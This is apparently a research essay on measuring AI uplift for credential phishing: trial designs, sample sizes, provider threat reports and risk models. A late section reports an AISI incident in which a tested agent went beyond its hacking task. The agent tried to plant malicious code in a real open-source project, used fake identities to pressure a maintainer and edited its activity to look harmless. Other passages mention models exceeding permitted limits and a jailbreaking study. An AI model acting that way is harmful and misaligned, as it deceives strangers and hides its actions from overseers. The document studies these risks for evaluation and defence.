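These tests will matter more for phishing as agents take over people's inboxes. Suppose that 2% of people who receive a certain email give up their credentials, and that agents read 10% of the mailboxes. If the agents never give up credentials, the overall rate falls to 1.8%. If they do so 45% of the time, it rises to 6.3%, even though people are no easier to fool. An attacker may also be able to test an email on a copy of a widely used agent before sending it, and an email that fools one copy could fool many others.

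## Randomized trials that give people an AI system

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial that randomly assigns some attackers an AI system. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in skill, persistence and other relevant traits, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI system. Researchers have run such trials for hacking and laboratory biology. The main ones found little clear uplift from 2025 chatbots, though they could have missed fairly large effects. No published trial appears to have tested computer-use agents in credential phishing.

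The field experiments randomly assigned recipients to different sets of emails, which allows a comparison of the emails but doesn't show how much an AI system helps an attacker. At Braunschweig, the researcher who wrote the human spear phishing emails never worked with the AI system, so the experiment can't show how much the system would have helped that researcher.

Comparisons without randomization are harder to interpret. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams. Agent use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones. But teams seem to have chosen for themselves whether to use an agent, given how unequal the two groups were in size. Experienced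 teams that used one may have been better prepared in other ways, and some weak teams may have turned to an agent because they were struggling.

### Trials of AI help with hacking

The research organisation RAND ran the main attacker-side trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The 157 participants attempted exercises in network operations, breaking into operating systems and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI.

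The exercises included three complete attack chains. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so they provide little evidence about uplift. Most estimated effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was probably too small to determine that. If the two skill groups were equal in size, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not. If 20% of unaided novices would finish the easiest chain, the researchers would have needed about 96 novices with AI and 96 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 38%.

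Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they are less reliable than the completion rates because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some slower people finish, those who finish with it are not comparable with those who finish without it.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to keep going. In phishing, AI might similarly help newcomers set up a first campaign, which would let more people attempt the crime without making experienced criminals much better at it.

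In *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, Mishra and Varshney (2025) compared AI assistance with ordinary internet resources in a laboratory phishing experiment with 30 novices. They reported a 400% improvement in task completion with AI.

RAND's result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in RAND's trial had up to eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot. The agent needed no expert guidance, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

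The agent ran on newer models than the chatbots and could carry out the steps itself, so the follow-up can't show how much of the improvement came from operating software. The challenges also had no defenders to detect and stop the attack. Still, the follow-up shows that a trial of people using chatbots can provide little information about what an agent does by itself, and that testing the agent alone takes few enough resources to include in every trial.

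### When a trial contradicts expectations

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants attempted five tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

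These models had done well on biology benchmarks. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. In fact, 5.2% of the AI group (4 of 77) and 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76) completed them.

The 95% interval for the difference in success rates ends at about 7 percentage points in AI's favor, so the data are incompatible with the forecast gain of 15 points. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

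The intermediate results are more favorable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps monitored across the later tasks. A phishing trial that records only account takeovers could miss such gains, so it should also record how far each participant gets.

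Other biology trials found more uplift for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions, programming and work with AI agents. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate. Phishing is more like these tasks than like laboratory work, because it requires no manual dexterity and much of it is reading, writing and using software.

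However, another explanation for Hong and colleagues' result could apply to phishing. Participants often failed to get useful help from models that could give it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and some hardly used the models at all. An agent that carries out the steps itself depends less on its user's ability to ask good questions. If difficulty getting help from the models was the main obstacle, agents could provide considerably more uplift than chatbots of similar ability.

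### Measuring work with and without an agent

A Microsoft trial with defenders could serve as a model for measuring attackers' labour. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial analysed results from 167 professional security analysts, who each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless.

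The control group saw the emails in random order. The "Aware" group saw a queue that began with the emails the agent had classified as malicious, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The "Blind" group saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had arranged them. Comparing the Aware and Blind groups separates the value of a well-sorted queue from the value of the agent's explanations.

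Analysts with the agent would have correctly identified 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they had skipped the emails it cleared and it had made no mistakes. This figure is calculated, because the analysts actually read all 25 emails. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to sorting the queue and leaving out cleared emails, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If a fifth of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

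The agent had been right about every email in the original sample, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would respond. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. The analysts' pay depended on speed and accuracy, so they had a reason to check the agent's work when it seemed worth the time.

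An attacker-side trial could measure working logins per hour of human attention in the same way. Some participants could receive captured test accounts in an order chosen by an agent, without being told that an agent chose it. This would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing promising accounts and how much from operating them. Researchers could also plant cases where the agent reports a valid password as invalid. If participants rarely notice, real attackers will also lose accounts to the agent's errors.

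### A trial for computer-use agents

A trial of agents needs more groups than these studies used. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. A phishing trial also needs a group that uses a chatbot.

| Arm | What it has | What it adds to the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | A phishing kit, bulk mailer and login scripts, all confined to the test environment | The baseline |
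| Chatbot | The same tools and a chatbot | The value of generated text and advice |
| Agent | The same tools and a computer-use agent running on the chatbot's model | The value of operating software |
| Agent alone | The same tools and agent, with a fixed goal and no participant | How much the person contributes |

Researchers would recruit novices and professional security testers, then randomize each group separately among the three human arms so that one arm doesn't end up with more of the professionals. In the fourth arm, the agent would run many times from the same starting point.

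The trial would have two parts. In the first, participants would write phishing messages for an awareness exercise approved by the recipients' employer and an ethics board. Reviewers who didn't know which arm a message came from would approve or reject it without editing it, since a reviewer who improved the text would become a human in the loop. If they rejected more messages from one arm, excluding those could bias the comparison, so the researchers should report click rates per message submitted as well as per message sent.

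Researchers would randomly assign recipients to attackers, and each recipient would get one message. The linked page would record attempts to enter credentials without storing the credentials. Nobody would use a real password or log in to a real account.

The second part would take place on test accounts in a sandbox. Every participant would get the same number of accounts, however many people had clicked on their messages. That way, even someone who writes poor messages could show what they can do after a click. A participant would succeed by retrieving a marker planted in the account, and the researchers would record how much human attention each attempt took.

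Researchers can estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the success rates of its two stages. Suppose 5% of the chatbot group's recipients submit credentials and the group gets into 40% of its test accounts, while the agent group achieves 6% and 60%. The estimated takeover rate is then 2.0% of recipients for the chatbot group and 3.6% for the agent group. Researchers would need to justify the assumption that the test accounts have the same protections as the accounts of people who fall for phishing.

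Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, which is infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. They interpret an infinite ratio as a sign that AI has enabled something previously impossible, but a small trial is too weak to support that conclusion. No successes among 20 people is compatible with an underlying success rate as high as 14%, so the control group may just have been unlucky.

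### How many attackers and recipients

The number of recipients needed depends mostly on the size of the difference in click rates. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

recipients. The value of z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the risk of finding a difference when none exists, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and is 0.84 for 80%.

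Researchers disagree about how strict these standards should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance level at 0.5% for new causal claims, to prevent false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues keep it at 5% but recommend 95% power, because they consider missing a dangerous capability worse than raising a false alarm.

| Standard | 4.1% against 10% | 10% against 12% |
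|---|---|---|
| 5% significance, 80% power | 290 | 3,800 |
| 0.5% significance, 80% power | 490 | 6,500 |
| 5% significance, 95% power | 480 | 6,400 |
| 0.5% significance, 95% power | 740 | 9,700 |

The main rates reported at Braunschweig were 4.1% for the human template and 10% for AI spear phishing. The difference between chatbot and agent users could be much smaller, since both can produce a well-written message. If it is around two percentage points, even the most lenient standard requires 13 times as many recipients as the Braunschweig difference would. Showing that there is no difference is just as demanding. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether an effect falls within limits chosen beforehand. If both true rates were 10%, confirming that they differ by less than two points would take about 3,900 recipients per arm.

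These numbers assume that every recipient's response is independent. In an attacker-side trial it is not, because a skilled attacker will do better than average with most recipients and a poor one worse. If each attacker writes to m people and the correlation between their responses is ρ, the sample is worth as much as an independent sample smaller by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 30 attackers, 100 recipients each and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the 3,000 recipients are equivalent to only about 500 independent ones. That is enough to distinguish 4.1% from 10%, but with a baseline of 10%, the trial could reliably detect only an increase to about 16% or more.

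At an average click rate of 10%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that attackers' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for one attacker to average 3% and another 17%. The correlation could be higher if each attacker sends everyone the same message, because click rates vary so much between lures.

Adding attackers helps more than adding recipients per attacker. If each of the 30 attackers wrote to 1,000 people, the 30,000 recipients would provide as much information as about 590 independent ones. With 60 attackers writing to 50 people each, the total would stay at 3,000 recipients, but the equivalent number of independent recipients would rise from 500 to about 870. To distinguish a 10% rate from a 12% rate with 100 recipients per attacker, each arm would need about 230 attackers and 23,000 recipients.

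Few trials are that large. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a later version of Paskov, Wei and colleagues' interview study, reports that the 16 trials they discussed with experts had a median of 110 participants and that only three had more than 1,000.

The part of the trial that uses test accounts could be much smaller if agents have a large effect on login rates. Distinguishing login rates of 40% and 60% takes about 94 independent attempts per arm. If each participant tries ten accounts, 35 participants per arm would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between one participant's attempts. A research team with a small budget would therefore learn more about computer use from test accounts than from a large email campaign.

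Detecting a difference in uplift between novices and professionals requires about four times as many participants as detecting an overall uplift of the same size, assuming equal numbers in both groups. A trial with 35 people per arm could estimate uplift for each group, but the estimates would be too rough to compare unless the groups' uplift differed greatly.

### Practice and prior skill

A trial would need fewer attackers if each one worked both with and without AI, because differences in skill between them would largely cancel out. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people fixing software vulnerabilities, uses this crossover design. Each participant solves two problems by hand and two with AI, with a 30-minute limit on each, and every problem appears in both conditions. Hidden tests then check whether each fix works.

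In a crossover trial, the order of the two conditions has to vary because people improve with practice. Some effects of AI also last after participants lose access to it. Someone who has watched an agent work through a login page may be faster on the next one without help. A crossover is therefore more suitable for short tasks on separate test accounts than for a whole phishing campaign, where participants could reuse a message the chatbot had written.

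Training participants beforehand can reduce practice effects, but if novices learn how to run a phishing campaign before the trial, it can no longer detect uplift that comes from getting them started. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a different kind of training, four hours on how to use AI, before randomization, so both groups began with similar preparation. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for people who had never used generative AI, but perhaps much more after six months of learning to use it. The trial should therefore report participants' experience with agents as well as with phishing.

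### Models that change during the trial

An AI system may change during a trial. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 on day 28 of their trial and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they measured the effect of access to a changing set of models. An expert on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available.

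Researchers can avoid model updates during a trial by getting the developer to keep one version available throughout, or by running an open model themselves. If neither is possible, they should run all the arms at the same time. An update would then affect the chatbot and agent groups together, though it might help one more than the other.

Keeping the model fixed does not stop the result from becoming outdated. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. This would save time, but it needs far more trials than exist in phishing, and Hong and colleagues' experience shows that benchmark results can be very poor predictors of what people achieve. Repeating a small set of tasks on test accounts with each new agent would update the estimate more dependably.

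### Safeguards on or off

Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the RAND trial, by contrast, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The RAND results therefore reflect both the models' ability and their developers' safeguards.

A trial with safeguards on estimates the uplift from the product as released, while one with safeguards off estimates what someone could do if the safeguards failed or a comparable open model became available. A developer could measure both by randomly giving half of the agent group each version in the same closed environment. The chatbot group would need the same split, because an agent that refused more often than the chatbot could otherwise appear less useful even if computer use was a real advantage.

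### Motivation and access to other AI

Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. A phishing trial can at least keep this information out of the steps that determine the results. Recipients don't know which tools an attacker used, and the program that checks for planted markers can run without that information.

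Real attackers work for money and can keep what they steal. Researchers can pay participants for each working login and deduct part of their pay for each locked account, which gives them a reason to be fast and careful. A flat hourly wage would be a poor substitute, because participants would lose nothing by giving up on a difficult account. Researchers can't reproduce the fear of arrest or the prospect of a large gain.

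Some people may refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, began a new trial of AI coding tools in August 2025 and concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were choosing not to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, an online essay, quotes METR's finding that 30% to 50% of surveyed developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial would underestimate its benefit.

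In a phishing trial, researchers should assign the tasks themselves and include people who give up in the analysis. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work. Excluding such people would undo the randomization if more of them left one arm than another. Researchers should also report how many gave up, because keeping people from abandoning tedious work is a different kind of uplift from making them more skilled.

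Labour is also harder to measure when one person can run several agents at once, as many developers now do according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing each task from start to finish would then overstate the labour involved. A participant may spend only ten minutes in total attending to five agents that each run for an hour, so researchers should divide the participant's total working time by the number of successes.

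The control group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use commercial tools after hours. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the devices they provided and kept the groups in separate rooms. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using AI occasionally. Blocking is practical for a few days of work on test accounts but much harder for a campaign lasting weeks.

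*Cyborg evals* proposes letting everyone use AI and comparing people who have the current generation with people who have the next. This removes most of the incentive to cheat or refuse. But if every new agent adds a little, researchers could find small uplift in each trial while the total since 2023 became large. They should therefore occasionally repeat the comparison with existing tools, even if recruiting people for it is difficult.

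## Evidence from real attacks

No trial can reproduce the conditions of a real attack, in which criminals work for money and their targets don't know that anyone is studying them. But outsiders see only parts of an attack, so the public record shows that attackers use AI for phishing but not how much it helps them. The best-known figure, which Microsoft published in 2025, almost certainly comes from the small experiment by Heiding and colleagues, not from real attacks.

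### What each observer can see

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Requests to its own models and the accounts that made them | Whether a message fooled anyone, and what the attacker did with other models |
| Mail company | Messages, links and attachments | Who or what wrote the message |
| Identity company, which runs login systems | Login attempts and some of what follows | How the attacker got the password, and whether a person or an agent typed it |
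| Police | Losses that victims report | Victims who never noticed or complained, and the attacker's tools |

To estimate uplift, an evaluator needs the success rates of attackers with and without an agent. The provider has some information about which attackers have an agent, and the other three have some about which attackers succeed, but the four rarely match their records with one another.

Microsoft runs both mail and login systems, so it sees more attacks than most organisations. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2025) says it screens 5 billion emails and analyses 38 million identity risk warnings on an average day. It still can't count AI-assisted attacks. An AI-written message that a criminal pastes into a bulk mailer reaches the recipient's mail system as ordinary text. Microsoft says many of the fraud attempts it blocked in a year, worth $4 billion in total, were "likely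 aided by AI content", but it doesn't give a number.

The report also gives two figures for how often intrusions start with phishing. Microsoft's incident investigators traced 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering (manipulating people into helping an attacker). In alerts from its Defender Experts service, phishing alone accounted for 35% of the ways attackers first got in. The figures cover different sets of cases, and neither measures how often phishing attempts succeed.

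### What AI providers report

AI companies publish threat reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total includes scams, covert influence campaigns and government surveillance, so it isn't a count of phishing groups.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one of the clearest phishing cases. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to the interests of Chinese intelligence. The accounts' activity overlapped with that of hacking groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. The users wanted help with phishing and with writing scripts. Someone had reportedly also sent phishing messages from an email address used to register one of the accounts. The shared address connects the AI use to real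 phishing, but it doesn't show whether any recipient gave up a password.

The newer cases are mostly scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes criminals who used ChatGPT to write opening messages for romance and investment scams. OpenAI says these messages "might be more engaging" and less obviously written by a non-native speaker, a plausible but unmeasured effect. In August, OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance, investment and fake-police scams run from Poipet in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

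In the phishing case and the February scams, a model wrote text or code for people to use. Those cases, like the browser scripts that Google's analysts observed, involved a person using existing tools and a chatbot. They can't show what a computer-use agent would add, even if every one of them succeeded.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The agent operated software and did most of the work, including collecting credentials, although some of the logins it reported didn't work. The attacks were espionage rather than phishing, and Anthropic had no comparable group of attackers without the agent. A skilled team using ordinary hacking tools might have broken into as many organisations, though perhaps with more labour.

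Attackers' own claims of success are unreliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on a Russian propaganda campaign. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their achievements. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims, and found that the operators had asked its models to suggest events they could take credit for. Phishers who answer to a boss or a paying customer have the same reason to exaggerate.

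OpenAI could still judge that campaign's impact because politicians had commented on it publicly. It rated the campaign at the second-highest level of a scale researchers developed for influence operations. Phishing is harder to rate this way because a stolen password usually leaves no public trace.

Provider reports also cover only the attackers that providers caught, who are an unrepresentative group. They omit anyone who runs an open model on their own computer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work, so even a detected group may have done its most effective work elsewhere.

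Koch concludes from reports like these that the immediate danger is the scale and credibility of attacks, not necessarily agents that carry out whole attacks by themselves. That is a fair reading of the OpenAI cases, but such evidence goes out of date quickly. Investigators need time to find, analyse and publish a case, and the best score on long computer tasks more than doubled between June and September 2026. Reports published in February therefore provide little information about what criminals could do with an agent in October.

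### Why crime figures don't identify AI

Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell by about 41% between 2021 and 2025, to 191,561, while reported losses rose from about $44 million to $215 million.

Chatbots came into wide use during those four years, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused phishing complaints to fall by two-fifths or the average loss per complaint to grow about eightfold. Both trends have more ordinary explanations. People may have stopped reporting messages that cost them nothing, or reported the same fraud under another category, and a few very large losses can raise the total.

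Counts of phishing sites, such as those the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, publishes each quarter, have a different weakness. They measure how many sites attackers put online rather than how many people they fool. If AI made fake sites cheaper to make, criminals might put up twice as many and catch the same number of victims. The count could also double because defenders got better at finding sites, or because criminals replaced blocked sites more often.

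New techniques can also cause a sudden rise in attacks without help from AI. In device code phishing, an attacker persuades someone to enter a code on a login page, which gives the attacker access to the account without a password. Of the device code phishing that Microsoft observed over twelve months, 93% occurred in the second half. ClickFix, which tricks people into pasting a harmful command into their own computers, surged from November 2024 and accounted for 47% of initial access in the Defender Experts alerts. An analyst who knew only that intrusions had risen while AI was improving could easily have attributed the effect of these two techniques to AI.

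The label "AI phishing" is also confusing because it can refer to phishing that uses an AI product or company as bait. ITPro's *Fake ChatGPT billing email targets work and home users* describes emails that imitate a ChatGPT invoice to steal passwords and payment details. It also cites a campaign, tracked by Microsoft, that used AI companies' names and sent up to 100,000 emails in one day. The criminals may have written all of these emails without AI. There is also no record of how many recipients responded to the campaign.

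### How one experiment came to look like field data

Microsoft says in its 2025 report that AI-automated phishing emails "achieved 54% click-through rates", compared with 12% for standard attempts. It gives no source for these figures. The only note in that paragraph of the report is attached to a later claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, and cites the preprint of Heiding and colleagues' experiment.

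Both rates match that experiment's results for its AI-written emails and its control email. Microsoft doesn't say it took the rates from the experiment, but two independent studies are very unlikely to have produced the same pair of numbers. To measure the rates in real attacks, Microsoft would also have needed to know which emails an AI system had written, and it couldn't give such a count even for the fraud it blocked.

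Later accounts separated the figures from the experiment. In a short summary of the report, Microsoft printed the 54% in large type beside a statistic from 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, so a reader would naturally assume that the click rate also came from Microsoft's monitoring. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* presented the result as something already happening to the public. The email company Paubox wrote that Microsoft's report had "measured" the rates, and described the 12% as the result for emails written manually.

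That last description reverses one of the experiment's main results. The 12% figure was for an adapted spam message, and the human experts' emails did as well as the AI system's.

The 4.5-fold increase is based on 17 clicks among 52 volunteers. With so few people, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 1.5 to 14.

An evaluator who listed the experiment and Microsoft's report as two sources would count the same 52 people twice. Anyone reviewing published evidence can easily make this mistake. Koch, for example, used industry reports partly because their publishers monitor so many systems, and he looked for evidence that converged. He didn't repeat the click rates, but a reviewer who did could mistake a repeated number for independent confirmation. Evaluators can avoid this by tracing each click rate back to the people who received the emails.

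### An agent that tried to deceive a real person

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent it was testing had tried to manipulate a stranger. The agent's task was a hacking challenge on a simulated network, but according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes.

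A maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, has to approve such changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run malicious code.

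This case is much closer to an attack with a computer-use agent than the cases in OpenAI's reports. The agent chose its targets, researched them, ran accounts on a live service and responded to what people did. It was trying to get code approved rather than obtain a password, but an attacker could use most of the same steps in credential phishing.

AISI also reports how many times it ran the test, which published accounts of real attacks rarely do. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

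| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs, about 21% of its total. This is not an estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because several of the nine runs may have had a common origin. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the out-of-bounds actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

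The conditions were unusual too. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents in other runs misbehaved even with the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional.

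AISI's public account does not explicitly identify the model that created the fake identities. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) infers that it was Mythos 5, because OpenAI said its model's two actions involved no social engineering.

This was one of several such disclosures in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own models went beyond their permitted limits during hacking tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. That is less plausible for AISI, a government body that has no model to sell and criticised its own monitoring in its report.

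Uplift depends much more on how often an agent's deception works than on how often the agent deceives people without being asked, since a criminal would ask. The incident provides almost no evidence on the success rate. AISI described only one maintainer's response, a refusal, and a single refusal is compatible with a success rate anywhere from zero to about 95%. A maintainer whose job is to inspect code from strangers is probably also harder to fool than an employee clearing an inbox. No human attacker made the same attempt for comparison.

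### Comparing attacks before and after a change

Researchers could learn more from real attacks by using events that change attackers' access to AI. The release of a new agent is one. If agents mainly help attackers log in to unfamiliar services, account takeovers should rise more at small services with unusual login pages than at large ones, where scripts already work. With A for the takeover rate at small services, B for the rate at large ones, and 0 and 1 for the periods before and after the release, the estimated effect is

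(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

For example, suppose takeovers rise from 40 to 60 per 100,000 accounts at small services and from 30 to 40 at large ones. Subtracting the rise of 10 at large services from the rise of 20 at small ones gives an estimate of 10 extra takeovers per 100,000 accounts. This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal rise in phishing.

The main flaw is that something else may have affected only the small services. If a phishing kit added support for them in the same month, its effect would look just like the agent's. Slow adoption could also make the agent's effect hard to detect. If attackers use the agent in only 5% of attacks and it doubles their success in those attacks, total takeovers rise by just 5%, which could easily be lost in ordinary monthly variation.

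Cutting off attackers' access to a model allows a sharper comparison because it affects known attackers on a known day. When OpenAI bans a phishing group that a mail company already tracks, the mail company could compare the group's messages and victims in the weeks before and after. But the group may switch to another model the same day. A small change would then show that the banned model was easy to replace, while AI as a whole could still be helping the group a lot. Some groups will also stop work for a while because they know someone has found them, which would make the model seem more useful than it was.

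### Decoy accounts

A decoy account has no real user and exists to attract attackers. Researchers could enter the passwords of several hundred decoys on real phishing pages, then record how many the attackers try, how soon they log in and what they look for. Workplace phishing simulations stop once someone enters their credentials, so this would provide data on the later steps. Researchers would also know exactly how many passwords they had entered, so they could calculate the share that attackers try.

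The main flaw is that agents use ordinary browsers, so researchers would have to guess from behaviour whether a person, a script or an agent was logged in. Even a small error rate matters when few attackers use agents. If agents made 20 of 1,000 logins, a detector that recognised 90% of agent logins and wrongly flagged 5% of other logins would flag 18 agent logins and 49 others. The researchers would report that agents made 6.7% of logins, when the true figure was 2%.

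Researchers could estimate these error rates beforehand by having people, scripts and several known agents log in to the same decoys, but they would need to repeat this as agents changed. Attackers may also recognise a decoy because its mailbox looks artificial, and leave before doing anything informative. Decoys can't show how persuasive a phishing message is, because the researchers submit the passwords themselves.

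### Shared records

An AI provider, a mail company and an identity company could combine their records of the same campaigns. The provider would identify attackers who used an agent, the mail company would count delivered messages, and the identity company would count account takeovers. They could then calculate takeovers per 1,000 delivered messages for campaigns with and without known agent use. In OpenAI's 2025 phishing case, an email address connected a ChatGPT account to phishing messages, so linking such records is sometimes possible.

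The main flaw is that the group without a known agent would include attackers whose agents nobody detected. Suppose that agent users take over 2% of targeted accounts and other attackers take over 1%. If 40% of the supposed non-users actually use an agent, their group's combined rate is 1.4%, and agents appear to raise the takeover rate by about 43% instead of doubling it. Attackers who run open models are especially likely to be misclassified.

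Even perfect records would not make the groups comparable. Skilled criminals may adopt agents first and would have done better even without them, as may have happened with the experienced teams in the hacking competition. Companies could reduce this problem by following the same groups over time, but they would need to share customer data, which privacy law and commercial caution usually prevent.

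### Coding incidents for agent use

Investigators already write up many attacks, and they could record the role of AI in a standard way. For each incident, they would note whether AI had no known role, wrote text, wrote a script or operated software. They would separately record the evidence for that judgement, the stage the attack reached and the other tools the attacker used. Two people could classify each case independently to see how often they agreed.

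Under this scheme, OpenAI's 2025 phishing case would count as text and scripts, with no recorded success. The AISI incident would count as operating software, with an unsuccessful attempt at deception and no human attacker. The fake ChatGPT invoice would count as no known role for AI, even though the email used the ChatGPT brand.

The main flaw is missing evidence. Attackers rarely leave a record of their tools, so "no known role" would cover both attacks without AI and attacks in which nobody detected it. Investigators may also be quicker to suspect AI when a message is well written or an attack succeeds, and this bias would make AI use look more closely linked to success than it is. The best evidence of agent use comes from providers' logs, so the number of recorded cases could double just because another company began publishing its findings.

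## Expert estimates and risk models

Companies have to decide whether to release a new agent before anyone has run the right trial or collected the right records. A risk model lets them combine the evidence that exists with expert judgement about the rest. It splits the yearly damage from a type of attack into four factors:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

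In a risk model, an evaluator can use data for one factor and an estimate for another. In a model led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, the AI systems of late 2025 multiplied the damage from phishing more than the damage from any of eight other kinds of attack. This ranking is weak evidence because the phishing estimates came from a language model playing the part of security experts, and the AI tests behind them measure hacking skill rather than skill at phishing.

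### How the model works

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose nine scenarios, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. They first estimated the damage in each scenario without AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. A security expert reviewed each baseline.

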